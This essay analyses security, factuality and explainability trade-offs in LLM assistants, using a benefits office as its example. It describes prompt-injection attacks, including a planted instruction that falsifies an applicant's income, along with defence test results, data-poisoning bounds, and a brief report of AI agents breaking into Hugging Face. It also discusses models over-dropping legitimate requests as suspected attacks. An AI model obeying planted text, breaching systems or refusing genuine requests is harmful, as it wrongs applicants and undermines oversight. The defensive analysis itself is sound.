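A record can help only if someone reads it critically. Researchers measure *overreliance* as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept:

$$\text{overreliance}=\frac{\text{wrong AI answers that the person follows}}{\text{all wrong AI answers}}$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and a clerk approves every draft. She makes the right decision in 95 percent of cases, but her overreliance is 100 percent. The overreliance measure also counts errors she would have made without the AI.

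*From Text to Trust* (2025) used this measure in an experiment where people predicted incomes and reoffending with the help of an AI model. Some participants also saw analyses written by an LLM, either all at once or one after another. The analyses did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the AI, so more explanatory text is not necessarily a safeguard.

Checkable evidence seems to work better. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on debt cases in which the court can rule without a defence from the debtor. Court attorneys had an average of about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor. In 4 percent, a major defect should have prevented the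 judgment, and in 10 percent the court should have reduced the amount. The creditor should have corrected other errors beforehand in 32 percent.

The team built an LLM assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the supporting quotation or table in the original filing. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster on the average requirement than those without it. On requirements that involved a lot of searching, the assistant reduced errors by up to 62 percent.

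This is encouraging evidence for records that point to their sources. But the students had more time and resources than court staff, and the comparison was with unaided review, so it does not separate the benefit of the citations from the benefit of the recommendations. Worledge and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while evidence they could check reduced this tendency.

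If the benefits office plans for only four minutes per file, reviewers may sign without really checking. Research assistants who checked the court files against written guidelines needed 14.1 minutes per case. At that rate, 10,000 of the office's files would take 2,350 hours, compared with about 670 hours at four minutes each.

Overreliance also appears in reports of actual harm, though nobody knows how common it is. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used three language models to classify 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. All three attributed 147 of them, or 11 percent, to overreliance. The models received only titles and descriptions, and the database is not a representative sample of AI use.

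### LAAF and the missing field tests

Chaturvedi and colleagues combine records and review in a framework called LAAF, the Layered Accountability Architecture Framework. It assigns responsibility in four layers:

- The model's provider documents the model and its training.
- The application's developer and the organisation that uses it record retrieved documents, filters and outputs.
- A named professional reviews the output and can overrule it.
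- The organisation investigates failures, audits the system and offers people a way to object.

The framework distinguishes a formal sign-off from a review in which someone questions the evidence. It proposes monitoring how often reviewers overrule the model and how long they take. Neither number is conclusive, because clerks may rarely overrule the model either because its drafts are good or because they review carelessly. The office could get a clearer measure by adding some drafts with known errors and counting how many of those errors its clerks catch.

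Chaturvedi and colleagues say they have not tested LAAF in any deployment. They assembled it from a literature of 122 studies, only 28 of which they rated as high quality, and they found that researchers had evaluated human oversight mostly in simulations. Their paper still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's high-risk duties, although the Omnibus postponed them. Lucas and colleagues compared the 18 measures in LLM-FACETS, a tool that lets compliance officers evaluate models without programming, with reference software. The comparison supports the tool's calculations but does not show that officers who use it catch more errors.

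LAAF assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, so it does not cover agents that act on their own. For those, Chaturvedi and colleagues say the record has to trace the origin of actions rather than of text, and the organisation needs a way to approve actions in advance, interrupt them and undo them. They also say that cases where every record is complete but the person objects to the rule itself would count against the framework. If the applicant with 1,850 euros thinks 400 euros is too little for a child, her file will show exactly how the office applied that amount, but she will have to take her complaint to whoever sets the amount.

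## Whether all three properties can hold at once

A component that strengthens one property can weaken another. For example, the record used to explain a refusal also contains payslips that someone could steal. Most research on such conflicts covers two properties at a time.

### Text that sounds like an instruction

A model can resist a planted instruction either by treating it as ordinary content or by dropping it. Most injection tests count both as success, but dropping text can cause errors because applicants' letters contain many legitimate sentences that sound like instructions. Suppose the applicant who earns 1,750 euros writes "please count my daughter, who moved back in with me in May". If the model drops the sentence as a suspected attack, it finds no child and applies a limit of 1,400 euros, so the applicant is wrongly refused.

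*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that distinguishes the two responses. In one example, the model must list the universities in a text that contains the inserted question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that follows the insertion answers "California". A model that treats it as content adds Stanford to the list, and one that drops it leaves Stanford out. The test has 1,168 examples of translating, editing, extracting or counting, and the researchers ran it on 48 combinations of models, settings and defences. The table gives their results for one small open model. DefensiveTokens is a defence that adds specially trained tokens to the prompt.

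| Llama 3.1 8B | Obeyed the planted text | Kept it as content | Dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% | 50.2% | 7.7% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 39.6% | 24.7% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 67.0% | 26.1% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 37.7% | 53.7% |

The rows don't add up to 100 percent because a model can both keep the text and obey it, or do none of the three. SecAlign and DefensiveTokens look equally secure on an ordinary test, but DefensiveTokens drops twice as much.

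Hermon and colleagues report that no configuration scored high on both security and "fidelity", which is closer to groundedness than to factuality. Their fidelity measure overstates the conflict because it counts every output that does not drop the text as faithful, even one that only says "California". By that measure, the larger Llama 3.3 70B scores 96.5 percent without a defence and 71.0 percent with SecAlign. But the share of outputs that kept the text as content rose from 57.1 to 70.1 percent, so SecAlign improved security and preserved more content.

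Further training reduced the conflict. The researchers taught the small SecAlign model to prefer keeping planted text over dropping it, and dropping it over obeying it. On editing tasks, which this training had not included, the share of planted text it kept rose from 43.2 to 80.6 percent, and it still obeyed less than 1 percent. The attacks were written in advance, so an attacker who adapts might do better. In 252 scenarios with tools, the stronger models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 obeyed none of the planted text but still dropped 27 to 47 percent of it.

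How suspicious a model should be depends on what its mistakes cost. Let α be the probability that a sentence is an attack, C_sec the cost of letting an attack through and C_fid the cost of dropping a legitimate sentence. Dropping the sentence is the cheaper choice when

$$\alpha>\frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}}+C_{\text{sec}}}$$

Suppose a wrongful refusal takes the benefits office two hours to correct on appeal. If a successful attack can only produce a wrong draft, correcting that also takes about two hours, so the assistant should drop a sentence only if it is more likely than not to be an attack. If the assistant can send files to strangers and a leak takes 200 hours to deal with, the threshold falls from 50 percent to about 1 percent, and the assistant should drop nearly every sentence that sounds like a request. A security monitor outside the model that blocks outgoing files prevents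 the leak, so the model can drop fewer genuine requests and give more accurate answers.

### Accuracy and unvetted training data

El-Mhamdi and colleagues see a conflict that starts in training. By security they mean that a model does not reveal its training data and that malicious contributors cannot distort it. They argue from four premises:

- The most accurate models need more text than anyone can vet. The English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, while a billion people who each write a page a day produce about 10¹⁵ words in a decade.
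- Models are most accurate when they memorise this text.
- People write very different things, so a malicious contributor is hard to tell from an unusual honest one.
- Some contributors are fake. Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone.

Training repeatedly averages vectors that describe how each contributor's data would change the model's parameters. The paper therefore studies how well anyone can estimate an average when some contributors lie. Suppose 999 people report −1 and one reports +1, and exactly one of the thousand is malicious. If the odd one out is malicious, the honest average is −1. If that person is honest and one of the others is malicious, the honest average is about −0.998. The data look the same in both cases, so any method is off by at least 0.001 in one of them. In general, with N contributors, f malicious ones and vectors of length up to Δ, the guaranteed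 worst-case error is at least

$$\frac{f}{N-f}\,\Delta$$

For a model with 10¹² parameters and one malicious contributor in a thousand, El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate a squared error of at least a million, which means an error of at least 1,000. They assume vectors with a length of up to a million, so the minimum error is only 0.1 percent of the maximum length, about the same as the share of malicious contributors. An attacker could still do damage by concentrating the error on one subject.

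The privacy result requires that removing any one person's data barely changes the model. The squared error then grows roughly with (d/N)², where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of people contributing data. An accurate model would therefore need far more contributors than parameters, but a model with a trillion parameters has over a hundred for every person alive.

People still disagree and create fake accounts, so those two premises hold in 2026. The premise about unvetted text probably still holds for general-purpose models, but the paper's evidence is old. It cites Google's PaLM from 2022, whose training data was half social media conversations. The premise about memorisation is the weakest for a finished product, because a product can retrieve facts instead of recalling them. The benefits assistant has to read payslips, but it does not need to have memorised any.

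The step from averaging to language models also has gaps. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a method able to solve every learning problem securely would have to solve averaging too, but a method that works only on language would not. They also cite a proof that poisoned data can do as much harm as false vectors, but that proof covers simple statistical models and makes assumptions that neural networks do not satisfy. They point out that training can resist poisoning if most contributors are honest and everyone supplies plenty of data of the same kind. A vendor who fine-tunes a model on payslips labelled by its own staff is much closer to meeting these conditions than a company that trains on the whole web.

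Even the two parts of this definition of security can conflict. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) describes an experiment in which six common defences against manipulated inputs all made it easier for an outsider to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. The effect may differ in LLMs, since Cresswell mostly discusses models that sort inputs into categories.

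### What an explanation gives away

Explanations can help someone copy a system. Suppose the income limit were secret and could be any of 4,096 whole numbers of euros. Someone who only learns whether each application succeeded would need 12 well-chosen applications to find it, because each answer halves the remaining range. A letter containing the sentence "you would have qualified with an income of 1,800 euros or less" reveals the limit at once. This is harmless when the limit is public law, but if the office used a secret score to detect fraud, people could use the same kind of letter to learn how to stay just below the threshold.

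The usual reply is Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if attackers know its design. This is a good answer for the assistant's permissions, because an attacker who knows that the monitor blocks all outgoing email still cannot send any.

Kerckhoffs's principle does not help where the secret is someone's personal data. If the office explained a refusal by quoting similar past cases, it could disclose another family's income, even if the rest of the system were well designed. A letter that uses only the applicant's own figures and the public rule avoids this. The principle also does not remove a vendor's commercial interest in preventing copies, which is why the EU Court of Justice requires courts to weigh trade secrets against the right to an explanation.

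Records can also improve security. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call them a security control because an organisation that cannot reconstruct which document or tool call led to an incident will struggle to prevent the next one. They recommend logging security-relevant events while keeping as little sensitive content as possible.

### Fluent reasons for wrong answers

A well-written explanation may persuade a clerk to accept a wrong draft. The experiments on overreliance gave mixed results, and the form of an explanation seems to matter more than whether one is given. An explanation such as "Her payslips do not show a regular income" is easy to accept without checking, while "income 2,750 euros, payslip, line 4" gives the clerk a specific line to check.

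A mathematical conflict between good performance and explanation comes from Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. Rao's theorem said that an explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. Suzuki and Wang add the model's performance and the difficulty of its task. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

$$\text{prediction loss}+\text{length of explanation}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\,[C(Y\mid X)]$$

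The prediction loss is low when the model gives high probability to the right output, as a good model does. C(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output Y from the input X. The explanation has to be completely faithful, which here means that someone could use it to calculate the model's output probabilities for every input. If the task is complex and the model is good, such an explanation must be too long for a person to take in.

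For a single question with a one-page answer, the inequality requires at most about a page of explanation, because the shortest program that produces the answer is never much longer than the answer itself. The inequality becomes restrictive when outputs are very long, or when thousands of questions and answers count as one output. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. A decision record already provides this kind of partial explanation for a single case.

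### No theorem for all three

No theorem appears to cover security, factuality and explainability together. The closest results concern other combinations. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves that when tasks are uncertain and an AI agent's owner enforces a meaningful safety standard, the agent cannot fully achieve three things at once: choosing the most useful action, reporting its confidence accurately and acting without approval. Any two are possible together. The paper calls this a structural trade-off rather than a catastrophic failure, because an agent can come close on all three.

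Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) write in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* that fairness, robustness, privacy and explainability are hard to achieve simultaneously, but argue that developers can soften or resolve the conflicts by modelling cause and effect. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports interviews in which finance professionals treated accuracy and legal compliance as non-negotiable, and ease of understanding as the deciding factor in whether a system is usable. The paper calls these three requirements a trilemma, but the interviews do not show that they are incompatible.

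Any theorem showing that security, factuality and explainability cannot all hold at once would need a premise about the task, for example that the system has to interpret free text written by strangers. Without such a premise, a simple form is a counterexample. If a clerk types an income and a number of children into it, a short program can apply the rule correctly, explain the result exactly and ignore every hidden instruction. All three properties then hold, apart from typing errors and ordinary software faults.

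### The arithmetic of three properties

If three properties hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all of them hold lies between

$$1-(1-p_1)-(1-p_2)-(1-p_3)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(p_1,p_2,p_3)$$

In the earlier example, where each property held in 95 percent of cases, these bounds mean that all three held together in 85 to 95 percent. If it is not known how the failures overlap, each property would have to hold in about 99.7 percent of cases to guarantee that all three hold together in 99 percent.

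Whether failures of the three properties occur in the same file depends on the design. In a bare model, one hidden instruction can cause a security failure, a wrong refusal and an invented reason in the same file. In the full system, a misread income leads to a wrong decision with a faithful explanation, because the letter reports the figure the software used. If each property's failure rate stayed the same, spreading the failures over more files would leave fewer files with all three properties. But it would also make the failures easier to catch, since an applicant who receives a faithful letter can see the wrong figure and contest it.

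For security, these averages can be meaningless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 files contain a hidden instruction, and the system fails on all 100 and on no others. It is secure in 99 percent of cases, but the attackers succeed every time. Attackers also choose the kind of file the system handles worst. The office should therefore report security separately, as the success rate of an attacker who knows the system's design and has a stated number of attempts.

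### One file through the whole system

The applicant earns 1,750 euros and has one child, so she qualifies. A document in her file contains an instruction to report her income as 2,750 euros. Her file goes through the components in this order:

| Component | What it secures | What it weakens or costs | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from a collection that only staff can edit | Factuality: the current 400 euros | Staff time to keep it current | An outdated entry |
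| Plan written before any model reads her file | Security: her file cannot add an action | Tasks that depend on a document's requests | A plan that misunderstands the task |
| Model that extracts her income and children | Factuality: reads varied documents | Security: the planted text reaches a model | A false or missing value |
| Rule engine | Factuality and explainability: exact calculation | Cannot judge unusual family situations | Correct reasoning from false values |
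| Recalculation with one child more and one fewer | Factuality: flags doubtful cases | Clerks' time | A false income |
| Monitor that allows only reading and saving a draft | Security: nothing leaves the office | Useful actions nobody has permitted | A wrong draft |
| Clerk who compares the draft with the payslip | Factuality, and security against false values | The most time of any step | Errors the clerk misses |
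| Decision record and letter | Explainability | Confidentiality: stores her documents | Why the model made its mistake |

Suppose the attack works and the model extracts an income of 2,750 euros instead of the 1,750 on the payslip. The monitor detects nothing forbidden. The rule engine compares 2,750 with 1,800 and proposes a refusal. The recalculation does not flag the case, because even with two children the limit would be only 2,200 euros. The clerk is the first who can catch the error, by checking the payslip. If she misses it, the last check is the explanation in the letter, which states that the office used an income of 2,750 euros, so the applicant can object.

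This last check works only if the recipient wants the error corrected. A person who earns 2,750 euros has a motive to plant an instruction that makes the model report 1,750. The office would then send a clear and faithful approval letter that states a false income, and the recipient would have no reason to complain. The clerk has to catch this error too, or the office has to find it in a later audit or by comparing incomes with tax records.

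### What the whole system costs

Careful review is probably the largest expense. At the pace of the careful reviewers in the Los Angeles court study, 10,000 files would take 2,350 hours. If the software flagged 2,000 files for careful review and clerks spent four minutes on each of the rest, the total would be 470 + 533, or about 1,000 hours. At 40 euros an hour, that would cost about 40,000 euros instead of 94,000. The saving depends on the software flagging the right files, which it failed to do in the attack above.

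Computing costs are harder to generalise about. Thompson's checking loop used up to 2.1 times as much computation, while in one experiment, web search made a lookup 538 times as expensive. Even a large increase may matter little if a draft costs a few cents and an hour of a clerk's time costs 40 euros.

Refusing tasks makes a system less useful, but a security score doesn't measure this. When other researchers reran CaMeL's tests, it completed at most about half of the harmless tasks. The office avoids most of this loss because its assistant does one repetitive job.

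Rules also need upkeep. When the supplement changes, someone has to update the document collection, the formula in the rule engine, the test cases and the letter template. If the office changes the amount to 410 euros in the collection but not in the formula, the letter may cite 410 while the engine still calculates with 400. The risk of such inconsistencies grows with every component that holds its own copy of a fact, so the office can reduce it by storing the amount once and having every component read it from there.

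To decide where to spend money on checking, an office needs to know how well supported each claim about its system is. Shaw would record each claim as a "credential" with four parts: the property, its value, how credible the value is and where it came from. For the benefits office, such a record might look like this:

| Property | Value | Credibility | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No email leaves the assistant | Always | High | Policy check on every action |
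| Extracted income is correct | 99% | Medium | Audit of 500 random files |
| Letter states the figures used | Always | High | Software fills in the letter from the log |
| Planted text does not change a figure | Unknown | Low | Only fixed attacks tried |

A single trust score would hide the last row.

### Tests of complete systems

None of the tests described so far measures security, factuality and explainability on the same cases. The CaMeL tests count completed tasks and successful attacks but do not check whether the agent's explanations are true. The court study measures accuracy and speed without an attacker.

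Gaur and Sheth come close to aiming for all three properties. Their framework, CREST, combines language models with explicit knowledge and is meant to provide consistency, reliability, explainability and safety. They mention prompt injection as a concern, but security against attackers is not one of the four goals.

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, tested a complete product, Nvidia's AI-Q research assistant, which plans searches and writes reports. They attacked it with and without defences and published 10,796 records of full runs. One part of the dataset covers security attacks, and the other covers attempts to produce harmful content. The paper lists hallucinated figures in reports as a safety risk, but neither part tests factual accuracy. Each record contains the run's inputs, outputs and tool calls, so researchers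 could measure factuality and explainability without running new attacks. They could check the reports against their sources and compare the agent's stated reasons with what it did.

A joint test for the benefits office could use 1,000 files with known correct decisions. Attackers would alter some of the files, see the results and try again. For each file, testers would record whether the decision was right, whether the attacker achieved anything and whether the letter's reasons were true. To check a reason, they could change the stated fact and see whether the decision changed as the letter implied. The test would show how often these failures occur in the same file, which separate scores cannot show.

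### Model optimism and model fatalism

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang name two extreme views and reject both. "Model optimism" is the expectation that better training or a stronger system prompt will make applications secure. "Model fatalism" is the view that nobody can secure an LLM because prompt injection has no perfect solution inside the model.

The optimists' best argument is that many added components guard against weaknesses that later models won't have. Claude Opus 5 resisted all but 0.2 percent of single injection attempts in Anthropic's test, and factual recall has risen quickly within a year. Hermon and colleagues found that the highest of three reasoning levels raised security by 12.6 percentage points on average and lowered fidelity by only 0.9, so one property can improve with little loss in the other. Added components also have faults, cost money and reduce the number of tasks completed.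 On this view, an office that builds an elaborate system today may spend years maintaining protection against errors that next year's model doesn't make.

That argument is strong for checks that compensate for poor reading or reasoning. It is much weaker for information that no training can put into the model, such as last week's change in the supplement or whether this clerk may see that file. A better model also can't work out from the text alone how much a leak would harm the office, so it can't choose the right level of suspicion without being told. And a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, as OpenAI agents demonstrated when they broke into Hugging Face.

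One reason to doubt that all three properties can hold at once is that any useful assistant has to let strangers' text influence its output. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang themselves observe that natural language serves as data, instruction, policy and evidence at the same time, and they warn that defences which work separately may fail together. For example, a malicious document might influence what the system retrieves, bias a summary, trigger a tool call and then hide the evidence in a report. Shaw adds that the statistical foundation of LLMs cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs.

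This is a good reason not to let a model alone decide whether to release a file or make a payment. But it does not show that the whole product is insecure, because a working monitor can make some harms impossible whatever the model writes. The fatalist is right that a false income can still get through, but offices that rely on people also miss some forged payslips.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider a layered approach the realistic position. Models should become more robust, and applications should still limit what the models can do, track where information came from, verify outputs and monitor behaviour. This is sensible, but it leaves open how many layers are enough, and their warning about combined defences also applies to these layers.

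A rough calculation can help the office decide whether to add a single layer. With 100 doctored files a year and a success rate of 0.2 percent, it should expect 0.2 successful attacks a year. If each leaks a file and costs 50,000 euros, the expected loss is 10,000 euros a year, and a monitor that prevents it for 5,000 euros is worth buying. If each only produces a wrong draft that costs 80 euros to correct, the expected loss is 16 euros a year, so the monitor is not worth buying. The optimist's case depends on the 0.2 percent success rate. If attackers succeed as often as Nasr and colleagues did against Meta SecAlign, the office should expect 96 leaks a year, costing 4.8 million euros.
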